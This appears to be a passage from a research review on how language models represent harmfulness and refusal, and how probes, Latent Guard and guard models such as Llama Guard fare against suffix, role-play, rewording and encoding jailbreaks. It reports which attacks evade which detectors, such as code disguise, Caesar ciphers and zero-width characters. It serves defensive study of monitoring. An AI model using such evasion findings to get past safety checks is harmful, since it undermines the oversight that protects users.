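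For each of seven categories of harm, the researchers searched for features that lie close to the refusal direction and affect whether Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B refuse. They called the features found in every category refusal features and those specific to some categories harm features. Setting the harm features to negative values weakened the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Doing the same to random sets of 100 times as many features weakened them by only 5% and 19%. This suggests that the models first represent a particular kind of harm, and that this representation then activates a general tendency to refuse.

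An attack could interrupt the sequence at either step. Yeo and colleagues wanted to test which step optimized suffixes affect, but the standard search failed to produce working suffixes for either model. They instead used readable phrases that present the request as fiction or satire. These phrases reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, most of the drop came at the word that marked the request as fictional. After that word, suppressing the harm features had much less additional effect.

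That pattern could arise because the phrase blocked the link from harm to refusal, or because it weakened the harm features themselves, leaving little to suppress. The suffix experiment measured only the strength of the refusal features, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Because the suffixes were ordinary phrases, the result may apply more to role play than to optimized gibberish.

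### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao and colleagues make the strongest case that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately. They started from the two clusterings described earlier, by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by refusal at the end of the prompt. They chose these positions after noticing that models often stop refusing when the formatting tokens after the instruction are missing, which suggested that refusal forms on those tokens.

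That observation is weaker evidence than it seems. Yeo and colleagues also found that removing the formatting tokens reduced refusals, but they attributed this to the model receiving input unlike anything in its chat training, not necessarily to missing refusal features. However, they found that the refusal features are strongest on those tokens, which supports Zhao and colleagues' choice of position.

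The clustering doesn't prove that there are two concepts, and Zhao and colleagues raise the main objection themselves. The last token of the prompt might also represent harmfulness, and the model might sometimes misjudge it. If the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would accept the request and represent it near the harmless ones, which would look the same as clustering by refusal.

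To answer the objection, they needed an intervention that affects the two concepts differently. Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so refusal alone couldn't distinguish them. They therefore followed each request with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer is then "Certainly", which sounds like agreement, for a harmful request and "No", which sounds like refusal, for a harmless one.

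| Request | Normal answer | After changing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly | No |
| Harmful, such as making a bomb | Certainly | No | No |

The researchers added the harmfulness direction for the harmless request and subtracted it for the harmful one. The answer reversed both times, whereas adding the refusal direction produced "No" in both cases.

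The "Certainly" in the first row is the most informative result, because a direction that only encouraged refusal should not produce it. The harmfulness direction must therefore affect something closer to the model's assessment of the request.

The evidence about the refusal direction is less clear. Zhao and colleagues take the "No" for the harmless request as a sign that the model's judgement did not change. But the refusal direction also turned the answer for the harmful request into "No", so it may make that word more likely whatever the model's judgement is. In a LessWrong discussion, one of the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" in this test is the rate of answering "No", and described refusal steering as eliciting refusal tokens directly. The test shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that adding the refusal direction leaves the model's assessment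 of harm unchanged.

The geometry also supports distinguishing harmfulness from refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1 in Llama-2, so an activation can move a long way along one while hardly changing along the other. However, *HARC* found that the separation varies by layer in Llama-3.1-8B, with the directions most alike around layer 12 and most distinct in the late layers. A harmfulness probe at a layer where the directions are similar might therefore pick up much of the refusal signal and fail along with it.

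### When harmfulness survives and refusal doesn't

If a jailbreak lowers only the refusal signal, a detector could still catch the prompt using the harmfulness signal. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard. It checks whether the activation at the end of the instruction is closer to the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests or to the centre of those for accepted harmless requests.

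They tested it on three kinds of successful jailbreaks: optimized suffixes, prompt templates, and persuasion, which argues for the request in ordinary language. The refusal signal fell across jailbreaks as a whole, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for only some kinds. Latent Guard caught 75% of the successful persuasion attacks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

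Two other studies measured both signals under particular attacks. The HARC figures were measured in late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, before the model starts to reply. The rows for reworded requests compare successful jailbreaks from WildJailbreak with explicit versions of the same requests, which the model refused.

| Attack | Refusal signal | Harmfulness signal | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona role play (DAN) | suppressed | remains high | *HARC* |
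| Automated rewriting (PAIR) | remains active | suppressed | *HARC* |
| Request disguised as code (CodeAttack) | near harmless level | near harmless level | *HARC* |
| Reworded requests, Gemma-2-2B | down 73% | down 49% | Yeo and colleagues |
| Reworded requests, Llama-3.1-8B | down 40% | down 10% | Yeo and colleagues |

Persona role play and the reworded requests on Llama fit well with the theory that jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal intact. On Gemma, the same kind of rewording weakened both signals. With automated rewriting, a harmfulness detector would miss the prompt but a refusal detector might catch it, which is the reverse of what the theory predicts. The code disguise would evade both detectors. A harmfulness direction is therefore a useful second signal, but it isn't generally more robust than the refusal direction.

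The harmfulness signal often returned once the model began to answer. *HARC* measured separate directions over the first 32 tokens of the reply, and replies to the role-play and rewriting attacks scored about as high for harmfulness as other harmful replies. Replies to the code attack scored in between. A detector that also checks the reply could catch some attacks it missed in the prompt, but by then the model has started to comply.

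In another probing experiment, Yeo and colleagues trained ordinary linear probes on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful prompts reworded into successful jailbreaks. The Llama probe labelled 97% of the jailbreaks harmful. The researchers counted these labels as errors because they wanted to predict whether the model would refuse, but the labels would be correct for a detector of harmful requests. However, the test set contained no harmless prompts, so a probe that labelled everything harmful would have done just as well. The Gemma probe labelled only about half of the jailbreaks harmful.

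*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) offers some further support from longer conversations. It found that, in most settings, directions read at the instruction separated harmful from harmless conversations better than directions read after it.

The evidence is thinnest for optimized suffixes. *HARC* left them out because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them, but that analysis tracked only the refusal direction. Ball and colleagues' orthogonal shift would include most of any change in harmfulness, since the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly perpendicular, but its size doesn't show whether harmfulness rose or fell. Arditi and colleagues mention that Zou and colleagues had found no significant change in a harmfulness representation under suffixes. Zhao and colleagues tested suffixes among other jailbreak methods and report that Latent Guard matched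 or beat Llama Guard 3 across them, but the persuasion result shows that a detector can beat that classifier without catching nearly every attack.

Tehabsim and colleagues' MTK detector missed the suffix attack until they added examples of it, which is another reason for caution. A particular detector can miss harmful content that remains in the activations.

In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. A suffix therefore can't change the activations of the request, so every safety direction has exactly the same score at the request's last word with or without the suffix. The heads in Qwen 1.8B stopped attending to the harmful instruction, but the instruction's activations still contained the information.

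The detector's input doesn't mark where the request ends and the suffix begins, so a last-token probe reads the suffix, and an average over all tokens includes it. But a probe that uses its highest running average can't score below the highest value that average reached before the suffix started. This may partly explain why Kramár and colleagues' probe of this kind missed so few jailbroken cyberattack requests.

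The same property may also explain that probe's many false alarms, because a long harmless conversation has many chances to produce one high value. The guarantee applies only to text after the request. Role play usually puts its framing first, where it can change the activation of every word that follows.

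## Harmful requests inside role play and other templates

A template attack usually adds text both before and after the harmful request, while a suffix attack adds it only after. The text before the request can change the request's activations, and the text after it separates the request from the last token, where many probes are applied. The request's wording usually remains, so one might expect even a probe that had learned only trigger words to catch it.

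Two 2026 experiments on open models tested a probe on the same requests with and without the wrapper to isolate its effect. One measured how many harmful requests the probe still detected after wrapping, and the other measured whether a harmfulness score detected the attacks that succeeded.

### The same requests with and without a wrapper

In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested probes like those used in SafeSwitch, a two-stage safety system. The first stage is a probe that reads the activation at the last token of the prompt. The second stage, which can make the model refuse, runs only if the probe predicts harm, so it never runs on a harmful request that the probe misses.

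Doda trained the probes only on plain prompts, then tested them on harmful requests from SorryBench that were not in the training data. Doda also put these requests into jailbreak templates from HarmBench, producing 900 wrapped prompts, and measured false alarms on harmless questions from XSTest.

| Share flagged as harmful | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
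| Wrapped harmful requests | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest questions | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The same probes caught at least 99% of plain AdvBench requests and 96% of plain HarmBench requests, so the drop didn't happen because the requests were unfamiliar. Lowering the threshold would catch more of the requests wrapped in templates, but the probes already flag 23% to 36% of the harmless questions. Doda counted every wrapped request as an attack, whether or not the model would have complied with it.

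### Why a wider probe doesn't help

Doda's probe computes 64 weighted sums of the numbers in an activation and classifies the prompt from those sums. Differences between activations that don't change these sums can't affect the result. The probe might miss harmful requests wrapped in role play or other templates because 64 sums are too few.

Increasing the number to 1,024 made little difference. The detection rate for wrapped requests rose from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo. This is probably because the wider probes were trained on the same plain prompts. If one feature already separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones, training does little to make the probe use another feature that would also work on wrapped prompts.

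Doda also measured how much of a given direction in activation space the probe can register:

visible energy = |Πd|² / |d|²

Here d is the direction, and Πd is the part of it that affects the weighted sums. If activations had only two numbers and the probe used only the first, then for d = (3, 4), Πd would be (3, 0) and the visible energy would be 9/25, or 36%.

The direction from plain harmless prompts to plain harmful ones had a visible energy of 9.0% on Llama, 12.3% on Mistral and 12.6% on OLMo. The direction from plain harmless prompts to the wrapped harmful prompts that the probe missed had only 3.5%, 2.4% and 3.2%. A random direction on Llama would average 1.6%, because 64 independent sums cover 64 of an activation's 4,096 dimensions. The missed prompts therefore differ from harmless ones mainly in ways that barely affect the probe.

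This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because Doda used the probe's own output to decide which prompts counted as missed. A missed prompt must score as fairly harmless on the probe, so its visible energy was likely to be low whatever the wrapper did. The direction to the missed prompts also includes everything else the wrapper changed, such as style and length. A low visible energy therefore doesn't prove that there is a usable harm signal the probe can't detect.

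### Where in the prompt the signal weakens

Doda next ran the same probe at every token of the prompts it had missed. There were 696 misses across the three models, and a search for the original wording located the request in 279 of them. In all 279, the probe's score passed the threshold somewhere within the request but was below it at the last token. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

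By contrast, in a sample of plain SorryBench requests on Llama, the highest score averaged 0.999 and the last-token score was still 0.929. The wrapper therefore seems to prevent a signal at the request from reaching the end of the prompt.

However, the highest token score in each *harmless* XSTest question also averaged 0.998 on Llama. Doda had trained the probe only on last tokens, and its scores on other tokens are evidently unreliable. A high score at the request is therefore poor evidence that the probe detected harm. A better test would put harmless requests in the same wrappers and check whether they score lower.

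Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and put both into the same role-play wrappers. The wrappers cut refusal rates on the harmful requests from 41–99%, depending on the model and the set of requests, to at most about 10%.

They then computed the difference in means between the harmful and harmless requests, which gave a vector r for plain prompts and a vector δ for wrapped ones. The share of the plain contrast that survived wrapping is

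share retained = (δ·r) / |r|²

For example, if r is (4, 3) and δ is (2, 1.5), the share is 12.5/25, or 0.5. Chowdhury and colleagues calculated this share at the tokens of the request and at the formatting tokens that introduce the model's reply.

When role play overcame the models' refusal, 75 to 80% of the contrast between harmful and harmless requests remained at the request, but only 9 to 14% remained where the reply begins. These figures come from late layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on AdvBench requests. The harmless requests had the same wrappers, so the wrappers' wording can't account for the contrast that remained at the request. The text before the request therefore left most of that contrast intact.

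When the model still refused, 26% to 30% of the contrast remained at the start of the reply. A probe that reads this position therefore has a much weaker signal even for failed attacks, and an even weaker one for successful attacks.

In Gemma, wrapping the prompts shrank the contrast between harmful and harmless ones as well as rotating it. The wrapped contrast was 95% as long as the plain one at the request, but only 25% as long where the reply begins. A defender could account for a rotation by fitting a new direction to wrapped prompts, but a smaller contrast leaves less for any direction to detect.

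These figures are group averages, so they don't show how many individual attacks a detector would catch. Chowdhury and colleagues also removed a short system message from the wrapped prompts on Llama and Qwen, which could have contributed to the change, but Gemma had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern. The result fits Yin and colleagues' finding that some middle-layer attention heads keep responding to harmful content during successful attacks.

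### Reading more than the last token

If the signal is stronger at the request, a detector could score every token and keep the highest score. Doda tried this, and the detector flagged 100% of both the wrapped harmful prompts and the harmless XSTest questions.

One high score anywhere in a prompt is enough to flag it, as with the running-average probe that Kramár and colleagues tested. If each token in a harmless prompt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a 20-token prompt would have a 64% chance of at least one. The problem is worse for a probe that was never trained on harmless text from the middle of a prompt.

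Doda's alternative uses the whole sequence of activations, which it first reduces to 64 numbers per token. It then fits two hidden Markov models, one to plain harmful prompts and one to plain harmless prompts. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that switches between a few unobserved states, each with its own typical range of values. Doda's models have two states each. For a new prompt, the detector compares how probable the sequence is under each model:

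score = (log p_harmful − log p_harmless) / T

Dividing by T, the number of tokens, stops long prompts from getting extreme scores just because of their length. Doda set the threshold using only plain training prompts.

| Model | Wrapped harmful requests caught | Last-token misses recovered | Harmless XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.1% | 236 of 250 | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.0% | 106 of 118 | 15.0% |
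| OLMo3-7B | 97.0% | 310 of 328 | 6.0% |

The sequence model caught more attacks than the last-token probe on all three models, with fewer than half as many false alarms. But the test contained no harmless requests in jailbreak templates, so the model might have flagged the wrapped prompts because of their style. XSTest's plain questions can't rule this out. Within individual test sets, the correlation between prompt length and score ranged from −0.03 to 0.48, but these correlations don't rule out an effect of the difference in length between the wrapped prompts and the XSTest questions. Doda presents the sequence model as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished detector and did not test it against adaptive attacks.

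Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, built a dataset that does have this control. Each harmful request has a harmless twin that shares most of its words. For example, a request about printing counterfeit banknotes has a twin about printing stage money. Both go into the same wrapper, either one of 257 public jailbreak templates or one of four encodings, so the wrapper gives a probe no information about which request is harmful.

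They trained probes on these wrapped pairs, using activations from 20 base models. One kind was a linear probe on the last token. The other read every layer and every token, smoothed the token scores and took the maximum. Wu and Wei defined a probe's error as 1 − AUROC and found that, with enough labelled examples, it fell with model size in a regular way:

error = A × N^(−α)

N is the number of parameters in the model, and A and α are fitted constants. For the probe that reads every token, this relationship held across the seven Qwen2.5 models on jailbreaks and the study's five other tasks. Harmfulness in wrapped requests therefore becomes easier to detect as these models grow, provided that the training data includes both harmful and harmless wrapped requests.

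The second kind of probe also shows that taking a maximum over tokens can work if the probe is trained for it, although it needs more data. On a different task, telling true statements from false ones, it needed about 9,100 labelled examples to outperform the last-token probe in a 32-billion-parameter model. These results use AUROC, so they don't show how many wrapped attacks either probe would catch at a low false positive rate.

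### Whether the score catches the attacks that work

A wrapped request can have harmful intent without getting a harmful answer. Luo and colleagues studied this difference between intent and outcome in the Llama-3.1-8B experiment mentioned earlier, which used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from JailbreakBench. They tested each request in plain form and in one of five wrappers, and used each wrapper equally often for harmful and harmless requests. Llama Guard 3 judged whether the replies were harmful.

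Wrapping requests in templates raised the number of harmful requests that succeeded from 5 to 27 out of 100. The AUROC of the detector's score for separating harmful from harmless requests fell from 0.936 to 0.803. The reported effects imply that wrapping lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1, and raised that of harmless requests by about 0.03.

Luo and colleagues inserted three learned vectors at a fixed place near the start of the prompt, then measured the last token's attention to them in 20 attention heads. They computed the main score from these measurements with a boosted-tree classifier, which adds the outputs of many small decision trees, rather than with a linear direction. Because the vectors' position is fixed, role play or another template can change what the detector measures but not where it measures.

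Successful attacks tended to score lower than failed ones, giving an AUROC of 0.220 for predicting success. The table shows how a filter that blocks high-scoring prompts would perform with its threshold set for a nominal false positive rate of 5% or 10%.

| | No filter | 5% setting | 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks blocked | 0 of 27 | 4 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| Failed attacks blocked | 0 of 73 | 31 of 73 | 59 of 73 |
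| Attacks let through | 100 | 65 | 33 |
| Successful attacks let through | 27 | 23 | 19 |
| Success rate among those let through | 27% | 35% | 58% |

At the 5% setting, the filter's recall on these harmful prompts is 35%, but it prevents only 15% of the harmful replies.

The number of successful attacks falls from 27 to 23 and then to 19, so the rising success rate in the last row does not mean that the filter makes the system more dangerous. At the 5% setting, the actual false positive rate was 5.7%, so the filter caught about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have with the same number of false alarms. Blocking an attack that would have failed can also be useful, because the sender may try again, and several attempts from one account may justify reviewing that account.

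### Do other internal signals show the same reversal?

Luo and colleagues repeated the test with four other internal signals and with Llama Guard, a separate text classifier. The first two AUROC columns show how well each score separates harmful from harmless requests, and the last shows how well it separates successful from failed attacks.

| Score | Harmful intent, plain | Harmful intent, wrapped | Attack success |
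|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to learned vectors (main score) | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Attention to inserted rare tokens | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention with nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to the whole system section | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Preference for refusal words | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
| Llama Guard | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

All five internal signals ranked successful attacks below failed ones. The preference for refusal words comes closest to a safety direction. A model scores each possible next word with a weighted sum of a rescaled activation, so the difference between the scores for refusal words and agreement words is a reading along one direction at each layer. But a boosted-tree classifier again combined the readings, so the result does not directly test a linear probe.

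Linear measurements support the same conclusion. Chowdhury and colleagues found a weaker contrast between harmful and harmless requests when role play overcame refusal than when the model still refused. Ball and colleagues found that their suffixes were more successful when they pushed activations further from the refusal direction.

A likely explanation is that these signals are related to the process that makes the model refuse. When that process responds weakly, the attack is more likely to work and the detector is more likely to miss it. Llama Guard doesn't read the target model's internal state, which may be why its verdict on the prompt was unrelated to whether the attack succeeded.

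The plain requests offer some support for this explanation. The main score had an AUROC of 0.128 for predicting which of them would succeed, so the reversal doesn't require a wrapper, but that figure is based on only five successes.

Results on other models also fit this pattern. With each model's own version of the score, the AUROC for success was 0.078 on Qwen, which had only ten successes, and 0.470, close to chance, on Mistral. Mistral complied with 68 of the 100 harmful requests even without a wrapper, which left few refusals for the wrappers to overcome.

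Differences between wrappers explain part of the reversal on Llama. Three of the five wrappers produced only two successes each, and wrappers with higher success rates tended to have lower average scores. After Luo and colleagues adjusted for each wrapper's average, the AUROC rose from 0.220 to 0.333. Its confidence interval, 0.236 to 0.444, was still below the chance level of 0.5.

The researchers also tried seven stronger attack methods on Llama and used two automated judges to label the results. Six of the 14 combinations of attack and judge had an AUROC clearly below chance, and none was clearly above it. With Llama Guard as the judge, 325 of 354 successful attacks passed the filter at its 5% setting.

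The number of successes depends on the judge. In the original experiment, Llama Guard labelled 27 replies harmful, but a second judge confirmed only 14 of them. The score's AUROC for predicting success stayed at 0.220, so the reversal holds with either judge.

### Training a probe to predict success

Luo and colleagues trained another boosted-tree classifier on the same internal measurements, this time labeling each attack by whether it succeeded. They kept all versions of a request in the same data split so the classifier couldn't memorize which requests succeeded.

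The classifier's AUROC for predicting which wrapped harmful requests would succeed was 0.930. A baseline that used only each wrapper's success rate scored 0.156 lower, so the classifier was using more than which wrappers work best. At its 5% setting, the harmfulness filter would let through 65 attacks, 23 of which would succeed. If the classifier blocked the same number of attacks, about 4 of the 65 it let through would succeed. This comparison covers only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show whether the two would raise equally many false alarms on ordinary traffic.

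The classifier's performance fell as the test prompts became less familiar. Its AUROC was 0.875 when Luo and colleagues held out one kind of wrapper at a time, and 0.725 on WildJailbreak, whose prompts don't follow the five templates. A simple classifier trained on word counts reached 0.651 on WildJailbreak, so the internal measurements added only a little. The result also depends on the judge. With the second judge's labels, the AUROC on the original wrapped requests fell to 0.883, and there were too few successes to show that the classifier had learned more than each wrapper's success rate.

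*What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) tests whether probes transfer across a wider range of attacks. Its dataset has 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. The methods include role play, altered spelling, many-shot prompts and instructions to begin the reply in a set way. The probes read the last token of the prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed.

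Probes trained and tested on the same methods were more than 80% accurate on three of the five models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods, left each one out of training in turn, and tested the probe on it. The table shows mean accuracy for a linear probe and two more complex kinds of probe.

| Model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Transformer probe |
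|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 47% | 52% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 55% | 56% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 55% | 62% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 51% | 48% |

Accuracy on the omitted method was often below random guessing. The exception was Ministral, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking explicit safety training. The more complex probes did no better overall than the linear one, so the poor transfer isn't simply a limitation of linear probes.

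Kirch and colleagues conclude that different kinds of jailbreak work through different features of the prompt. That is plausible, but a probe could rank the attempts on a new method correctly and still have poor accuracy because of its threshold. On Llama-3.1-8B, the methods' median success rate was 4% and the highest was 40%, so a threshold suited to methods that succeed more often might not suit the new method. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that a universal feature might exist that their probes could not find.

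Kirch and colleagues' results conflict less with Luo and colleagues' 0.875 than they appear to. Luo and colleagues' five wrappers all put plain-language instructions around a readable request, so leaving one out of training still leaves four similar ones. Leaving out one of Kirch and colleagues' methods can leave no similar attack in the training data. A probe for attack success may therefore work on a new role-play template but fail on a different kind of jailbreak.

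A success probe is also harder to maintain than a harmfulness probe, because whether an attack succeeds depends on the model. After each substantial update, a developer has to rerun the attacks and judge the new replies. The developer can reuse harmfulness labels, which depend only on the request.

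## Encoded and disguised text

Encoding removes or disguises the words of the request, which most role play does not do. The attacker rewrites the request in a cipher, in a computer format such as Base64, or with look-alike or invisible characters, and relies on the model to recover the meaning. People who attack deployed systems by hand use encodings too.

When an encoded request gets past a safety system, either the system never recovered the harmful content or it recovered the content and didn't act on it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, call these capability failure and policy failure. The two need different remedies, but an attack success rate counts them together.

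After a capability failure, the activations don't contain the text's content, so a better decision rule wouldn't help. The defender has to decode the text first or teach the model the encoding. Blocking all unreadable text would also work, but it would stop legitimate users who paste in encoded data. After a policy failure, the content is already in the activations, so the defender can retrain the model to judge it correctly or add a probe that detects it directly.

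When a chat model can't read an encoded request, the failure is often harmless because the model can't help with the request either. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five models on 2,100 prompts. The models could still largely understand prompts with invisible characters, but encodings that hid the words reduced harmful compliance almost to zero because the models mostly failed to understand the request. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't decode Base64, although two larger Qwen models gave some harmful answers to Base64 requests.

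The risk is greater when a small model screens requests for a more capable one, because the small model may be unable to read a request that the larger model can answer.

### Two readings from one pass

Zhang and colleagues studied two guard models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). Guard models judge whether a request is safe but don't answer it, so the results don't show what a chat model would represent or do.

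The researchers took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and encoded each one in 19 ways. Twelve of the encodings were ciphers or computer formats, such as Base64 and Morse code. Two reversed the order of the words or characters. The other five changed the characters, for example by replacing letters with look-alikes (homoglyphs) or inserting invisible zero-width characters.

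The researchers ran each prompt through the guard once and took two readings. The first was the guard's verdict, based on comparing its scores for the "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The second came from a logistic probe fitted to the plain requests and applied unchanged to the encoded ones. A probe refitted to encoded text could have learned any difference between the two sets of prompts, even if the guard had not decoded them.

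For a harmful request, the readings combine as follows:

| | Guard blocks it | Guard lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| Probe detects harmful content | blocked on content | policy failure |
| Probe detects nothing | blocked without decoding | capability failure |

The table is valid only for encodings on which the probe works. Zhang and colleagues labelled the others "unmeasured", and much of their paper is about how to identify them.

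### How 17 readable encodings became three

The probe could read any of 32 layers at either of two tokens, and the researchers used whichever of the 64 combinations gave the highest AUROC. The best of 64 scores can be high by chance. To account for this, they shuffled the "harmful" and "harmless" labels 200 times and recorded the best of the 64 scores each time. An encoding passed if fewer than about 5% of the shuffles gave a best score at least as high as the one from the real labels.

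By this test, the probe worked on 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. Since the guards blocked almost none of the ciphers, this result would have suggested that they represented the meaning of most ciphers internally but still let them through. Zhang and colleagues then added stricter checks.

The harmful requests averaged 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8, and this difference remained under every encoding. Ranking the requests by length alone gives an AUROC of 0.654, so a probe could score above chance using only length. The researchers repeated the test but shuffled labels only among requests of similar length, which kept the length difference in the shuffled data. In this test, the number of readable encodings fell to six for Llama Guard and seven for WildGuard.

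**Undecodable encodings.** A guard model only gives verdicts, so the researchers asked the general-purpose model underlying each guard to decode the text. The Llama model never decoded 12 of the 19 encodings, and the Mistral model behind WildGuard never decoded 14. If the guards can't decode these either, the probe's scores on them must come from something other than decoded content. The Llama-based guard could then have read at most seven encodings, so at least ten of the original 17 passes for that guard were false positives. WildGuard could have read at most five, so at least seven of its 12 passes were false positives.

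These encodings also provided a minimum score for the others:

floor = mean AUROC on undecodable encodings + 2 × standard deviation

Four encodings per guard cleared the decoding floor. The floor excluded the most striking result of the first analysis, which came from a Caesar cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The probe had detected harmful content in 77 of 100 requests while Llama Guard blocked none, but the underlying Llama model couldn't decode that cipher at all.

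**Unseen requests.** The researchers trained the probe on 200 plain-text requests and tested it on encoded versions of the same requests, so it could have memorized the label of each one. To prevent this, they fitted the probe to half of the plain requests and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

The probe on Llama Guard failed on full-width characters (wide versions of ordinary letters), with an AUROC of 0.706, just below the floor of 0.707. A gap of 0.001 means little on its own, but the probe also scored lower on this encoding than on the undecodable Caesar cipher.

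Each encoded request came with a sentence naming the encoding, and that sentence alone might make a guard more likely to block the request. WildGuard blocked 25 of 100 harmful requests written with combining marks, which add accents and similar marks to letters. But it blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain-text requests that came with the same sentence, so its verdicts on that encoding couldn't be interpreted.

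| Check added | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle test | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffling within similar lengths | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Testing on unseen requests | 3 | 4 |
| Accompanying sentence | 3 | 3 |

### What the guards read and still let through

The three remaining encodings were the same for both guards: look-alike letters, zero-width characters and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues treat reversed word order as a control because it leaves every word intact.

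The table gives counts per 100 harmful requests. The last column, which is not in the paper, is a quarter of the number missed.

| Guard and encoding | Blocked | Missed | Missed, but probe detected harm | A quarter of those missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, look-alike letters | 92 | 8 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama Guard, zero-width | 83 | 17 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Llama Guard, reversed words | 65 | 35 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
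| WildGuard, look-alike letters | 75 | 25 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| WildGuard, zero-width | 71 | 29 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| WildGuard, reversed words | 73 | 27 | 2.7 | 6.8 |

The main result is for zero-width characters, where Zhang and colleagues report about 8 policy failures per 100 requests for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. Before they tested on unseen requests, the figures were 17 and 23. The earlier figure for Llama Guard would have meant that all its misses were policy failures.

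They consider the result established for both guards because the ranges across splits, 2 to 16 and 2 to 14, exclude zero. But zero is too low a baseline. The probe flags a request as harmful if its score is higher than those of 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so it would flag about a quarter of the missed harmful requests even if their scores were distributed exactly like those of harmless ones.

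Llama Guard's 8.1 is nearly twice that baseline, although the range across splits includes the baseline. WildGuard's 6.8 is slightly below baseline. Zhang and colleagues consider their counts lower bounds because a probe that can't recognize individual requests tends to detect fewer of them. Even so, the evidence for a policy failure is only suggestive for Llama Guard and weak for WildGuard.

There is stronger evidence that the guards represent harmful content in zero-width text. On unseen requests, the probe's AUROC was 0.767 for Llama Guard and 0.772 for WildGuard, against floors of 0.707 and 0.661. The signal seems weaker, though, in requests the guards missed. Across the six rows of the table, the probe flagged 63% to 79% of all harmful requests, but only about 48% of Llama Guard's zero-width misses and 23% of WildGuard's. This resembles Luo and colleagues' finding that successful jailbreaks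 tend to score as less harmful than failed ones.

Even where the content is present in the activations, the guard's verdict may not depend on it. To test this, the researchers would have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the verdict changes, which they have not yet done.

### Why the ciphers count as unmeasured

Neither guard blocked more than two of 100 harmful requests in any of the 12 ciphers and computer formats. The underlying models couldn't decode most of the encodings, which suggests that these were capability failures. But a linear probe that reads one token at one layer can miss content that is at another token or layer, spread over several tokens or stored in a nonlinear form, so Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the guards failed to decode the ciphers.

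The low block rates show that neither guard rejects text simply because it looks encoded. Zhang and colleagues also report that the guards rarely blocked a request in which the probe detected nothing, but this result is less reliable because they used a lenient threshold and tested the probe on requests used to train it. At the usual threshold, testing on new requests raised the number of such blocks from at most 4 per 100 to between 7 and 26.

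The guards can also give very different results on the same text. Llama Guard blocked 85 of 100 harmful requests written in full-width characters, while WildGuard blocked none.

### Teaching the model the cipher

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tested the role of understanding more directly by comparing a chat model before and after it learned a cipher. They trained a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations from plain-text conversations about biological weapons. During training, they based the probe's prediction on the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows to reduce the influence of any single alarming word.

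They then fine-tuned the model to read five character-level ciphers, using enciphered conversations and examples that explained each cipher, but kept the probe the same. The paper gives AUROC as a percentage.

| Cipher | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric character codes | 61.26% | 97.97% |
| Reordered letters (Fibonacci positions) | 61.95% | 98.78% |
| Grid coordinates (Polybius square) | 61.49% | 97.07% |
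| Swapped neighbouring letters | 64.17% | 98.94% |
| Random letter substitution | 61.50% | 98.72% |

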